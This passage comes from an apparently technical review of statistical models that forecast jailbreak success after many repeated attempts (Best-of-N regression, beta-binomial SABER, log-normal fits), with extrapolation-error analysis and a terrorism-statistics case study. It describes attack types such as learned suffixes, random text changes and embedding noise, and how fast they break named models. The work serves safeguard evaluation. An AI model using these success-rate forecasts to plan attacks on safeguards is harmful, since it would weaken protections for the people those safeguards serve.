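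The log-linear curve won the comparison, but it may not predict the loss better for larger amounts of text. A log-linear curve normally means that the loss falls by a fixed amount each time the data double, so the predicted loss would eventually become negative. The curve's success suggests that the eight points show little sign of the levelling off that a power law plus a constant predicts.

Feng and Frank limit their conclusion to the models and fitting procedure they tested. They used the same training settings for every amount of text, and when they tried seven alternatives, the original settings were not the best in any of 20 comparisons. Better settings for each amount of text might have changed the shape of the curve. The error estimates also came from only three selections of text, so the weights in the fit were uncertain.

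## How errors grow outside the range of the data

Extrapolation errors can come from choosing the wrong formula, since two formulas that fit the same data equally well can give very different forecasts. They can also come from uncertainty in the fitted parameters, even if the formula is right, or from a change in the process that produced the data. A standard confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in the parameters.

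### Uncertain parameters

A straight line fitted to n points has an error that depends on the position along it. Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response*, a lesson from an online statistics course, gives the variance of the line at x_h as

s²·[1/n + (x_h − x̄)²/Σ(x_i − x̄)²]

Here s² is the variance of the points around the line and x̄ is the mean of the x_i. On a log-log plot of failures against attempts, x is log N. The 1/n term comes from uncertainty in the line's height. The other term comes from uncertainty in its slope and grows as x_h moves away from x̄. Predicting a new measurement, instead of the line itself, adds another s² for the scatter of that measurement.

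Suppose a researcher has nine independent points, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 10,000 attempts. The standard error of the line is 0.33s at 100 attempts, the middle of the data, and rises to 0.61s at 10,000, 1.09s at a million and 1.58s at 100 million. Hammett's *Notes on uncertainties in extrapolating a multiple regression*, written for predictions about fusion reactors, warns that errors in the coefficients are correlated. A line that falls too steeply tends to start too high, and the two errors partly cancel. Ignoring the correlation would give a standard error of 1.67s at a million attempts, about 50% too large.

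These errors grow slowly because the formula assumes that the line continues. According to Penn State, the formula applies only to values within the scope of the model, and the errors must be independent and normally distributed with equal variance. The errors in success curves are not independent, and a forecast beyond the data may fall outside the model's scope.

If the exponent is wrong by δ, extending the line over D factors of ten makes the forecast too high or too low by a factor of 10^(δD).

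| Error in the exponent, δ | One factor of ten | Three factors of ten | Six factors of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 1.06 | 1.19 | 1.41 |
| 0.05 | 1.12 | 1.41 | 2.0 |
| 0.10 | 1.26 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

D is measured from the middle of the data, where the height of the line is best known, so some of the error is already present at the last measured point. With 159 requests and b = 0.31, the standard error of b is at least 0.025, as calculated earlier. This gives a 95% interval of about ±0.05, which grows to a factor of two in either direction over six factors of ten.

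The error is much larger when a researcher asks how many attempts an attacker would need to reach a given success rate. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) notes that halving a quantity that follows a power law takes 2^(1/b) times as many resources. Reducing it to a hundredth takes 100^(1/b) times as many, or 49 million times as many attempts if b = 0.26 and 360,000 times as many if b = 0.36. The same uncertainty of ±0.05 around b = 0.31 therefore makes the answer uncertain by a factor of more than 100.

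### The wrong formula

Suppose the true failure rate after k attempts is 0.9·k^(−0.5) + 0.1·k^(−0.05). As in Kazdan and colleagues' example, a small group of very hard requests eventually accounts for most failures. A researcher who measures failure rates of 37.4% at 10 attempts and 16.9% at 100, then draws a straight line through the two points on a log-log plot, gets an exponent of 0.34.

| Attempts | True failure rate | Straight line | True rate divided by prediction |
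|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.9% | 7.7% | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 7.2% | 3.5% | 2.1 |
| 100,000 | 5.9% | 1.6% | 3.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.1% | 0.7% | 7.1 |

The line predicts that almost every request will have succeeded after a million attempts, but one in twenty still has not. The line keeps its exponent of 0.34, while the true local exponent falls from 0.39 at ten attempts to 0.29 at 100 and 0.06 at a million. Measuring the two starting values more precisely would not reduce the error, because the calculation already uses their exact values.

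The second example uses the real results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a success rate of 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000. The power laws in −log ASR and in the failure rate, compared earlier, both pass exactly through these two results. So does a third curve, which assumes that 15% of requests never succeed and that failures among the rest follow a power law. The 15% is hypothetical, but the failure rate could level off there because some requests are truly resistant or, as shown earlier, because false flags were corrected after sampling stopped.

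| Attempts | Power law in −log ASR | Power law in the failure rate | 15% of requests never succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 62% | 64% | 67% |
| 100,000 | 88% | 87% | 82% |
| 1,000,000 | 93% | 92% | 84% |
| 100,000,000 | 98% | 97% | 85% |

At 1,000 attempts, inside the measured range, the curves differ by at most five percentage points. A single batch on 159 requests would have a standard error of nearly four points, so it would hardly separate them. At a million attempts, 7% of requests remain unbroken on one curve and 16% on another. Zhao and Ren note that estimating a floor adds uncertainty that is tied to the slope. Here, adding the 15% floor raises the exponent of the remaining power law from 0.21 to 0.40. The higher exponent makes the attack look faster in the short run, while the floor makes it look less successful in the long run.

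The direction of the error depends on whether the local exponent of the failure rate rises or falls. If −log ASR follows a power law, the exponent rises from 0.17 at 100 attempts to 0.24 at 10,000, and a straight line fitted to the failure rate underestimates later success. If 15% of requests never succeed, the exponent falls from 0.30 to 0.13 over the same range, and the line overestimates later success. The exponent also rises if success chances are log-normally distributed. A rising exponent is more dangerous for a developer deciding whether a safeguard is strong enough, because the forecast underestimates the attack.

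Even a slow drift in the exponent can cause large errors over a long extrapolation. Suppose the exponent changes by c with every tenfold increase in attempts, and the researcher extrapolates using the slope over the last factor of ten in the data. After D more factors of ten, the forecast is wrong by a factor of 10^(cD(D+1)/2). With c = 0.05, the error is a factor of 1.12 after one factor of ten, 2.0 after three and 11 after six. A constant error of 0.05 in the exponent gives the same 1.12 after one factor of ten, but only 2.0 after six.

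### A change in the process

A curve that fits its data perfectly can still forecast poorly if conditions change. A forecast of what attackers will achieve after release assumes that the requests, model, attack and judge all stay as they were in the test, but a developer may update the model, or attackers may find a better method. More attempts in the original test narrow the confidence interval but give no information about the new conditions.

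Zhao and Ren make the same point about training, where a change in the data or the optimisation method can alter the curve itself. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) tested this directly by training a neural network to predict how the accuracy of language models develops on various tasks, then comparing its forecasts with those of standard formulas. The formulas did progressively worse as the test cases became less familiar, and failed badly on new model architectures. The direction of their errors also varied, with a logistic curve overestimating the accuracy of a model with 150 million parameters and underestimating that of a model with one billion.

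### The probability of an attack as deadly as September 11

All three sources of error appear in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, in which Clauset and Woodard (2013) asked whether the attacks of September 11, 2001 were deadly enough to count as an outlier. They used a database of 13,274 deadly terrorist events worldwide between 1968 and 2007. The attack in New York killed 2,749 people by their figure, and the next largest event, a 2007 truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, killed about 500. The extrapolation from the second-largest event to the largest was therefore less than a factor of ten.

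Clauset and Woodard removed the New York attack from the data and modelled only events with at least 10 deaths. A power law with density exponent γ = 2.4 passed the goodness-of-fit test (p = 0.40). Likelihood ratio tests did not clearly favor it over a log-normal (p = 0.78) or a stretched exponential (p = 0.44), or the reverse, so they kept all three models.

To measure the uncertainty, they used a bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on many resampled versions of the data. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew a new record of the same length at random from the real events, so some events appeared several times and others not at all. They then refitted the tail and computed the chance that at least one event in it would kill 2,749 people or more. They averaged these chances to get the estimate for the whole period. For the power law, they also ran a version that chose the cut-off again in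 each round.

| Tail model | Cut-off | Estimated probability, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | fixed at 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law | chosen in each round | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | fixed at 10 deaths | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | fixed at 10 deaths | 11% | 6–17% |

Clauset and Woodard summarise the result as 11–35% and conclude that the attack was not a statistical outlier. That range covers only the four estimates themselves. Their uncertainty intervals together span 6% to 67%.

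Under the power law, the chance that an event with at least 10 deaths reaches 2,749 is (2749/10)^(1−γ), or about one in 2,600 when γ = 2.4. With 994 such events, the chance that at least one reaches 2,749 deaths is 32%. Clauset and Woodard give the exponent an uncertainty of ±0.1. From 10 deaths to 2,749 is 2.44 factors of ten, so by the rule for δ and D, an error of 0.1 changes the chance per event by a factor of 1.75. The chance of at least one event that large over the whole period is then 20% for γ = 2.5 and 49% for γ = 2.3.

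The cut-off had a large effect too. In 15% of the rounds, the best cut-off was 4 or 5 deaths, which gave a heavier tail with an average γ of 2.21 and widened the interval. Applying a single power law with γ = 2.4 to all events, including those with one death, lowered the estimate to 18%. Under that model, 4.0% of events would kill at least 10 people, but 7.5% did. For events in economically developed countries alone, the estimate was 2.8% when the algorithm chose the cut-off and 22.5% when Clauset and Woodard fixed it at 10. A second database, with a broader definition of terrorism, gave a worldwide estimate of 53%.

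Clauset and Woodard then forecast the chance of at least one such attack between 2012 and 2021. If the number of deadly events stayed at about 2,000 a year, the three models gave 19%, 31% and 46%. With 400 events a year the power law gave 12%, and with 10,000 a year it gave 94%. The assumed number of events therefore affected the forecast more than the choice of model did. The forecasts also assume that the distribution of deaths per event stays the same, which Clauset and Woodard say is unlikely in the long term.

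### The objections and the reply

Six comments appeared with the study, all titled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. Reich and Porter (2013) fitted a generalised Pareto distribution, a more flexible family that includes the power law but also allows thin tails and an upper limit. It gave a probability of 9% with a cut-off of 10 deaths, 1% with a cut-off of 50, and practically zero with a cut-off of 100. They asked whether all 853 events above the lowest cut-off were comparable to September 11, and noted that ordinary thunderstorms are poor evidence about the rainfall of tropical storms.

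But only 33 events lie above the cut-off of 100, too few to determine the shape of the tail. The 90% interval for the shape parameter included values that give a bounded tail and values that give a heavy one. Reich and Porter acknowledge that the power-law estimate was much less sensitive to the cut-off. Some of that stability comes from the formula, because a power law has only one exponent and cannot bend to fit the most extreme events. Reich and Porter also quote a review in which Davison, Padoan and Ribatet write that such extrapolation "requires an act of faith" in the model.

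Mohler (2013) objected to the method of choosing the cut-off. The method minimises the gap between the model and the data, which is necessarily small among the few largest events, so it can favour a model that fits medium-sized events but misses the extreme ones. For attacks with explosives, Mohler instead fitted a power law whose exponent changes at 80 deaths. This lowered the estimated probability of an attack as deadly as September 11 from 37% to about 4%. Mohler chose the break by eye and conceded that the 43 events above it might be too few.

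He also checked the model's plausibility by looking at the size of the largest expected event. With γ = 2.4, there is a 5% chance that the deadliest event in a sample of this size kills more than about 12,000 people, and a 1% chance that it kills more than 37,000. If attacks with knives or guns could never kill so many, a single power law for all attacks would be wrong for the largest ones. Schoenberg (2013) suggested a tapered distribution, which seismologists use for earthquakes and which falls off exponentially at the largest sizes. Under that distribution, September 11 might be an outlier after all.

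Other objections concerned the assumption that a single, unchanging process produced the data. Gill (2013) thought that the two groups of preferred cut-offs might reflect different eras of terrorism mixed in one record. Schoenberg added that people react to forecasts about them, which can make the forecasts come true or fail. White (2013) compared the problem to forecasting assassinations of US presidents. No president had been assassinated by 1864, so a forecast based on the historical record would have predicted none for the next 40 years, but three were assassinated by 1901. A forecast made in 1902 from the previous 40 years would have predicted about five in the twentieth century, but there was one. White calls the example "hardly definitive", and with only four assassinations, chance could explain much of the pattern.

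Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) simulated data for which the true probability was known, running each of six set-ups 1,000 times, and counted how often the 90% bootstrap interval contained that probability. It did so about 90% of the time in four set-ups, but only 64% and 71% of the time in the other two. In one of those two, the data came from a generalised Pareto distribution, and the fit tended to make the tail too heavy. In the other, the tail was a true power law and the algorithm had the correct cut-off, so a bootstrap interval can be too narrow even when the formula is right.

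In their *Rejoinder* (2013), Clauset and Woodard replied that flexible models risk overfitting, and that the risk grows as a higher cut-off leaves fewer events. Changing the cut-off also changes the sample, and they said that statistics has no clear method for comparing models fitted to samples of different sizes. They gave some priority to the power law because it was the only tail model with published mechanisms for the frequency of large attacks, though they admitted that researchers still disagreed about whether any of those mechanisms was correct. They thought the surest way to reduce the uncertainty was to identify and test mechanisms that could produce the tail. The existing data could not show which model was right, and an untested mechanism is a weak reason to prefer one forecast to another.

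### What a back-test can show

A back-test can reveal a badly wrong formula or a curve that bends sharply. It is more informative than a good fit because the researcher did not adjust the curve to the held-back points, but it directly tests the forecast only as far as those points extend.

The mixture in the first worked example would probably pass a back-test over one factor of ten. The line through the results at 10 and 100 attempts predicts that about 12 of 159 requests will still be unbroken after 1,000 attempts. The true expected number is about 16, but chance could easily produce that difference in so few requests. If the researcher then accepts the power law and extends a new line through the results at 100 and 1,000 attempts over the next three factors of ten, the line predicts a failure rate of 2.0% after a million attempts, when the true rate is 5.1%.

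Several back-tests on successive parts of the same curve would reveal more. In this example, a line through each pair of neighbouring points underestimates the failure rate at the next: 7.7% instead of 9.9%, then 5.8% instead of 7.2%, then 5.2% instead of 5.9%. Random errors would vary in sign, so repeated errors in one direction suggest that the exponent is drifting. This is weaker evidence than three independent tests would give, because all the points come from the same requests.

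Passing a back-test also does not show that a formula is the right one. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fitted a power law and a more flexible formula with a changing slope to the benchmark accuracy of language models trained with up to 6×10^21 arithmetic operations. It then used both to predict the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as many operations. Both had average errors below three percentage points. The power law did slightly better overall, but the flexible formula did better in some cases. A test that extends training compute by less than a factor of ten gives little reason to choose between formulas whose predictions may diverge over a further factor of 1,000.

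An error that is small in percentage points of success can be large relative to the failure rate. In the first example, the forecast for 10,000 attempts is off by only 3.7 percentage points, but the true failure rate is twice the prediction. Hughes and colleagues reported an average back-test error of 4.4 points for text attacks. An error of that size would be a fifth of the failure rate at a success rate of 78%, but more than four times the failure rate at a success rate of 99%.

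A back-test can only check forecasts within the range of the data. Kazdan and colleagues had 10,000 attempts per problem and say they could not measure single-attempt success rates below about one in 10,000. Developers may need forecasts several orders of magnitude beyond that range, where there are no measurements to check them against. The held-back attempts also come from the same experiment as the rest, so even a back-test spanning many orders of magnitude cannot show what will happen when the model, the attack or the mix of requests changes.

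## Competing models of repeated jailbreak attempts

Researchers have proposed several methods to forecast how many harmful requests will succeed after many attempts. The methods all use a judge's verdicts on up to 10,000 attempts at each of a few hundred requests. They differ in their assumptions about the hardest requests, and forecasts beyond the range of the data depend mostly on those assumptions.

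### The Best-of-N regression

Hughes and colleagues made the first of these forecasts in December 2024 by regressing log(−log ASR) on log N, as described earlier. In their back-test from 1,000 to 10,000 attempts, the mean error across all their attacks was 4.6 percentage points, slightly higher than for text alone.

The forecasts were consistently too low where success rates were high. Extrapolating a straight line produces this error when the local exponent rises with N, so these results were some early evidence that a single exponent might not be enough.

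The regression uses only the average success rate across requests, although the curve is determined by how the successes are spread among them. The later methods fit that spread and derive the curve from it.

### Fitting the spread of difficulty

Schaeffer and colleagues sorted the requests into bins by observed success rate, then chose the distribution that best matched the counts in each bin. They used a Beta distribution, or the similar Kumaraswamy distribution, rescaled to a maximum below 1, because on many test sets only 1% or 10% of attempts succeed on even the easiest item. On artificial data with a known exponent, the method was as accurate as least squares and used 100 to 10,000 times less computation.

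Kazdan and colleagues found a bias in this method. They drew 10,000 success chances evenly between 0 and 1, simulated 100 attempts for each, and fitted the binned distribution. The fit put far too much weight near zero. On real data, the method consistently underestimated success after many attempts, as expected from a fit with too many hard problems. Schaeffer and colleagues had used the method only to estimate exponents, and Kazdan and colleagues extended it to forecasts.

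They attribute the bias to the unequal widths of the bins. Binning also treats each observed rate as exact, which is risky when successes are rare. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row. If it does, it lands in the lowest bin with far harder requests.

Their replacement is a beta-binomial model, which needs no bins. If the success chances follow a Beta(α, β) distribution, the probability of s successes in n attempts on one request is

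C(n, s)·B(s+α, n−s+β) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function, Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x+y). The researcher picks the α and β that maximise the product of these probabilities over all requests, then computes the success rate for any N from the fitted distribution. The number of attempts n can differ between requests.

Kazdan and colleagues use that freedom to distribute attempts unevenly across problems. Each new attempt goes to the problem with the fewest successes so far, or to the least-tried one if several tie. This rule depends only on past results, so it multiplies the likelihood by a factor that does not depend on α or β, and the estimates stay valid. They also prove that, for a simpler estimator and with the true success chances known, the best number of attempts on a problem is proportional to √[p(1−p)^(2k−1)], where p is the problem's success chance and k is the number of attempts in the forecast.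 This is largest at p = 1/(2k), so for a forecast of 1,000 attempts, the most informative problems are those where about one attempt in 2,000 succeeds.

An artificial example separates the effect of the likelihood from that of the sampling rule. It had 64 problems, a total of 256 attempts, and success chances spread evenly between 0 and 1. The typical errors in the forecast for 1,000 attempts, as square roots of the reported mean squared errors, were:

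| Fitting method | Equal attempts per problem | Adaptive attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Binned Beta | 17 points | 5 points |
| Beta-binomial likelihood | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |

Most of the improvement came from the likelihood, but the test favoured it because an even spread is itself a Beta distribution (with α = β = 1), which the model could match exactly. On real data, Kazdan and colleagues combined their likelihood with adaptive sampling and gave the rival methods equal attempts, so those results do not show how much each change contributed. They say the effect of the sampling rule was hard to isolate there.

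The real jailbreak data came from Hughes and colleagues, who stopped repeating each request once it succeeded. For an easy request, the number of successes in 10,000 attempts therefore has to be inferred from when that one success occurred, which makes the jailbreak comparison weaker than the one on mathematics problems.

The method's main limitation is its assumption that success chances follow a Beta distribution. As the number of attempts grows, the fit converges to the Beta distribution closest to the true distribution of success chances. Kazdan and colleagues note that if the true distribution is not Beta, the forecast may not converge to the true success rate, however many attempts are made.

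### SABER

Feng and colleagues fit the same beta-binomial likelihood but use less of it. Their preferred estimator, a version of a method they call SABER, takes only α from the fit and anchors the curve to the measured success rate after n attempts:

ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n)·(n/N)^α

For example, if 25% of requests remain unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the forecast is that 25% × 10^(−0.4), or about 10%, will remain unbroken after 1,000 attempts. Anchoring removes the dependence on β and corrects part of the error when the Beta distribution fits poorly.

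They tested it on 12 combinations of three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two judges. For each combination, they generated 10,000 outputs on each of the 159 HarmBench requests, drew 100 per request at random, and forecast ASR@1000 from those. The mean absolute error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline. The paper's introduction gives 1.25 instead of 1.66, and a later passage gives 1.8 and 9.4 for what appears to be the same setting. This report uses 1.66 and 12.04 because they are the averages of the 12 rows in the results table.

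The baseline is easy to beat because it treats each request's observed success rate as exact. A request with no successes in 100 attempts gets a success chance of zero. A request with even one success gets a chance of at least 1% per attempt, which makes success within 1,000 attempts practically certain. The baseline's forecast for 1,000 attempts is therefore almost exactly the share of requests that succeeded at least once in the first 100.

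Feng and colleagues made a more informative comparison, between the anchored formula and the Best-of-N regression. The anchored formula had a lower average error when forecasting from 100 attempts to 500 and from 200 to 1,000. This is a fairer test of the regression than the one by Kazdan and colleagues, who used a formula that can predict success rates above 100%.

Nine of SABER's 12 forecasts were too low, two were too high and one was exact. Of the combinations scored by the HarmBench classifier, the table shows the four in which at least one request should remain unbroken after 1,000 attempts. The first column of numbers gives the success rate after 100 attempts, taken from the baseline's forecasts because they reproduce it. The exponents are average slopes between 100 and 1,000 attempts.

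| Attack and model | Failure rate at 100 | Forecast at 1,000 | Measured at 1,000 | Forecast exponent | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned suffixes, GPT-4.1-mini | 36.6% | 25.7% | 24.8% | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Random text changes, GPT-4.1-mini | 22.8% | 10.6% | 7.4% | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Random text changes, Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 3.6% | 2.5% | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Learned rewriting, Llama 3.1 8B | 13.5% | 3.6% | 1.3% | 0.57 | 1.00 |

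In the last row, the forecast is wrong by only 2.3 percentage points but predicts almost three times too many unbroken requests. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method underestimates success more often than it overestimates, and they leave the cause for future work. A local exponent that rises more than a Beta distribution allows would explain this bias.

They also checked directly whether the success counts fitted a beta-binomial model. Nine combinations passed at the 5% level, one was marginal and two failed. The marginal one had the largest forecast error, 6.05 points, but the two failures had errors of 0.50 and 2.29. A pass with 159 requests is weak evidence for the Beta distribution. A wrong distribution can also still forecast well over a single factor of ten.

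The fitted distributions explain why random text changes overtook learned suffixes by the fifteenth attempt on GPT-4.1-mini, as mentioned earlier. The suffixes have α = 0.16 and β = 0.44, while the text changes have α = 0.37 and β = 2.14. These values give success rates of 27% for the suffixes and 15% for the text changes after one attempt, about 48% for both after nine, and 75% and 90%, respectively, after 1,000. The suffixes work immediately on many requests, but there are also more requests on which they almost never work. Anyone comparing the attacks after only one attempt would therefore mistake the suffixes for the greater long-run risk.

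SABER can also be inverted to estimate how many attempts a given success rate requires. From 200 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues estimated that three combinations would reach 95% after 466, 382 and 197 attempts. The true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. The first two estimates don't extrapolate far beyond the 200 attempts measured, and the third lies within that range.

The number of requests limits the precision of α. In the earlier Beta example (α = 0.4, β = 4) with 159 requests, the standard error of α cannot fall below about 0.036, even with unlimited attempts on each request. In a simulation with a fixed total of 10,000 attempts, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely by making ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests. Their confidence interval for the forecast includes the uncertainty in α but treats the anchor as exact. If the 159 requests are a sample from a larger population,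 the example's failure rate of 26.4% after 100 attempts has a standard error of 3.5 points. This is a relative error of 13% in the anchor, compared with about 9% from α in a forecast for ten times as many attempts.

### A crossover to exponential decline

The Beta models predict that the failure rate will eventually follow a power law and continue to do so as attempts increase. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) instead reports a crossover from a power law to an exponential, which, according to Biroli's summary, happens once the number of attempts is large enough. The paper's model draws on the physics of glasses, in which a system can get stuck in many different states.

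The difference between these models would matter a great deal to a developer. Doubling the attempts lowers a 10% failure rate to 8.1% under a power law with b = 0.3, but to 1% under a pure exponential.

Biroli argues that the crossover may come from the test set rather than the model. As explained earlier, the failure rate of any finite set decays exponentially once only the hardest request is left. If that request has a chance p of success on each attempt, the failure rate for a set of P requests after N attempts becomes (1−p)^N/P. The crossover begins at about 1/p attempts.

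Biroli's own data show this change. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with the Granite judge, the hardest of 400 requests succeeded about once in 111 attempts. The local exponent rose smoothly to about 2, then rose sharply to around 100. By then the curve no longer described a group of requests, because the expected failure rate after 300 attempts was already below one in 1,000, or less than half a request out of 400.

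To test the explanation, Biroli drew 300 random subsets at each of several sizes and recomputed the curves. Larger subsets followed the common curve for longer before turning exponential. If every request had shared the same minimum success chance, adding requests would not have delayed the switch to exponential.

But a judge's false flags can create such a minimum. Granite raised false flags on even the hardest requests, so adding harder ones would not delay the crossover indefinitely under that judge. Biroli calculates that a uniform false-flag rate of 0.3% would cap the delay at about 330 attempts. With the stricter HarmBench classifier, the fitted crossover is near 20,000 attempts, beyond the range of the data.

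The finite-set explanation is convincing for the Qwen data, but Biroli did not reanalyse Halder and colleagues' data. Repeating their measurement with more requests and a more accurate judge would show whether the crossover moves.

### Log-normal success rates

Biroli's model treats a jailbreak attempt as analogous to a particle escaping over a barrier. Each request has a fixed barrier set by the language model's safety training, plus one that varies randomly with each alteration of the request. Five parameters describe how these barriers vary and how they are correlated. When every attempt uses a new alteration, the results depend only on the mean and standard deviation, across requests, of the negative natural logarithm of the single-attempt success rate. Biroli assumes distributions that make this quantity approximately normal, so the success rates are approximately log-normal.

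A log-normal distribution has fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution. As shown earlier, its local exponent keeps changing as N grows. For large N, the exponent is about W/σ², where σ is the standard deviation, m is the median success rate and W is the Lambert function of N·m·σ². Biroli adds a second term to this approximation, W/[2(1+W)²], which matters mainly at small N.

For each of two Qwen models, Biroli took 400 requests from AdvBench, another public collection, altered each request in 100 ways, and generated 300 outputs per alteration. Biroli estimated the five parameters with a likelihood fit to these outputs, treating requests that never succeeded as censored observations. Biroli then tested the fit on a separate run of 10,000 new alterations per request, with one output per alteration.

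For the 3B model with the Granite judge, the local exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no plateau. This is the paper's most striking result, but it has the weakest support, because the judge's flags were mostly wrong and the result extends into the region where only a few requests remain. The spread was also unusually small (σ = 0.55), which makes the exponent rise quickly. With the HarmBench classifier, σ was 1.16, and the formula gives exponents of about 0.2 at 100 attempts, 0.75 at 1,000 and 1.7 at 10,000.

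The 7B model gives better evidence. No single request accounted for more than half of its failure rate until 5,000 attempts, so the finite set of requests had little effect on the exponents below, which are based on the HarmBench classifier's verdicts. The last column is for a Beta distribution with α = 0.68 and β of about 126, chosen to match the measured exponents at 30 and 3,000 attempts.

| Attempts N | Measured exponent | Log-normal, fitted to 100 alterations | Beta, matched at both ends |
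|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| 300 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 3,000 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

A Beta distribution's local exponent is roughly α·N/(N+β), which rises until N is much larger than β, so a rising exponent alone does not rule out a Beta. The measured exponent counts against the Beta because it rises too steadily. If a Beta is chosen to match the measured exponent at both ends of the range, its exponent rises too fast in the middle and has almost levelled off by 3,000 attempts, when the measured exponent is still climbing. The Best-of-N power law fitted to the first 100 attempts does worse, with a local exponent that never exceeds 0.28 over this range.

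### How well the log-normal model forecasts

Biroli took three models fitted to the 100 alterations and compared their forecasts for 100 to 10,000 attempts. The table converts the reported average errors in the log failure rate into factors, so 1.5 means the forecast was typically 50% too high or a third too low.

| Model and judge | Log-normal | Beta | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Granite | 1.22 | 1.64 | 20 |
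| 3B, HarmBench | 1.04 | 1.55 | 2.6 |
| 3B, both must agree | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.7 |
| 7B, Granite | 1.23 | 1.94 | 2.0 |
| 7B, HarmBench | 1.07 | 1.72 | 1.6 |
| 7B, both must agree | 1.05 | 1.40 | 1.4 |

The log-normal model performed best in all six comparisons. The Beta model was much better than the power law on the 3B model but no better on the 7B model.

These forecasts used far more data than readers might expect from the phrase "from 100 to 10,000". The log-normal fit used all 300 outputs for each of the 100 alterations, or 30,000 outputs per request, three times as many as the test run. Outputs from the same alteration are correlated, so they provide less information than 30,000 independent attempts would, but still a lot about requests that succeed once in several thousand tries. The result is good evidence that the log-normal shape is right in this range. It does not show that forecasts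 from 100 outputs per request, the number SABER used, would be as good.

How hard requests were handled mattered as much as the choice of distribution. Estimating the log-normal parameters from separate fits to each request meant dropping requests with fewer than three successes. When Biroli did this, the log-normal's error factor on the 7B model, with both judges required to agree, rose from 1.05 to 1.67, which was worse than the Beta fit's 1.40.

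Biroli also fitted the model to a random half of the requests and forecast the other half. Under the stricter labels, its forecasts were off by average factors of 1.05 to 1.16, compared with 1.27 to 1.61 for the Beta. With Granite on the 3B model, both did badly, with factors of 2.9 and 3.9, because one or two requests determined the end of each curve.

A second set of 200 requests, from HarmBench, gave a less decisive result. With Granite, the error factors were 1.3 for the log-normal, 1.5 for the Beta and 6 for the power law. With the stricter labels, all three were within 10% of the true value. At the end of that run, 43% of the requests had still not succeeded according to the HarmBench classifier, and 68% had not when both judges had to agree. The failure rate had therefore fallen by at most a factor of 2.3, and the three curves differ little over so small a range.

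The experiments covered five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and only the two Qwen models had the long runs needed to test forecasts. Nearly all runs altered the request by adding random noise to the model's numerical representation of it. Biroli tuned the strength of the noise for each model so that a typical request succeeded in 1% to 5% of attempts. One run instead altered characters, as Hughes and colleagues did. It supported the same distribution but gave different parameters. On the same model, changing only the type or strength of the alteration moved σ between 0.5 and 1.6, so the rate at which the exponent rises depends on the alteration used.

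### Do the data decide between Beta and log-normal?

The two distributions can give similar results on a small test but very different forecasts. In the earlier Beta example, a log-normal distribution with a median of 3.1% and σ = 2.38 nearly matches the Beta results at both 10 and 100 attempts.

| Attempts N | Failure rate, Beta | Failure rate, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.3% | 58.6% |
| 100 | 26.4% | 26.3% |
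| 1,000 | 10.6% | 6.5% |
| 10,000 | 4.2% | 0.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.67% | 0.001% |

With 159 requests, about 17 would remain unbroken after 1,000 attempts under the Beta distribution and about 10 under the log-normal, a difference that chance could partly hide. After 10,000 attempts, about 7 and 1 would remain. Experiments of the current size can therefore distinguish these two particular curves if the judge is accurate enough.

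Within the range of the data, the evidence favours an exponent that keeps rising. Biroli's forecasts are the strongest evidence. SABER's tendency to underestimate success, on different models and with different attacks, and the low Best-of-N forecasts where success was high also support a rising exponent. This evidence doesn't show that the distribution is exactly log-normal, because a mixture of several kinds of request could bend the curve in a similar way. With the Granite judge, Biroli did find that the average barrier differed between the six categories of HarmBench requests.

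The statistical tests of log-normality add little, because Biroli ran them on the separate fits to each request, which exclude the hardest requests. On the 3B model, these fits excluded 98 of the 400 requests when both judges had to agree. The tests therefore covered the middle of the distribution but missed much of the left tail, where the Beta and the log-normal differ most.

The data can't be used to distinguish between the models beyond 10,000 attempts. A distribution could look log-normal down to success chances of one in 10,000 and then follow a power law, or it could include some requests that never succeed. Feng and colleagues give a formula that allows for requests that never succeed, but their 12 tests use the version without them.

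Existing data would allow a more direct comparison of the models, using the version of Vuong's test for success counts described earlier. Feng and colleagues and Biroli each have about 10,000 outputs per request, generated without stopping at the first success. Biroli compared forecast errors instead of running this test.

Settling the shape of the tail would take many more requests. If the Beta example were true, an experiment would need about 2,400 requests, and as many as 24 million outputs, to have 100 requests still unbroken after 10,000 attempts each. The judge would also have to be far more accurate. A false-flag rate of one in 100,000 would still mark about 10% of fully resistant requests as broken after 10,000 attempts, and the HarmBench classifier's rate in Biroli's audit was roughly 60 times higher. Neither paper tested the most capable commercial models, which may refuse more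 consistently, so the part of the curve that these experiments could measure may be of little use for predicting how those models behave.

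## Many-shot attacks and the number of examples in the prompt

A many-shot attack adds harmful examples to a single prompt instead of repeating the attempt, so the horizontal axis of the fitted curve is the number of those examples, n. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) points out that calling a learning curve a power law means little unless one names its variable.

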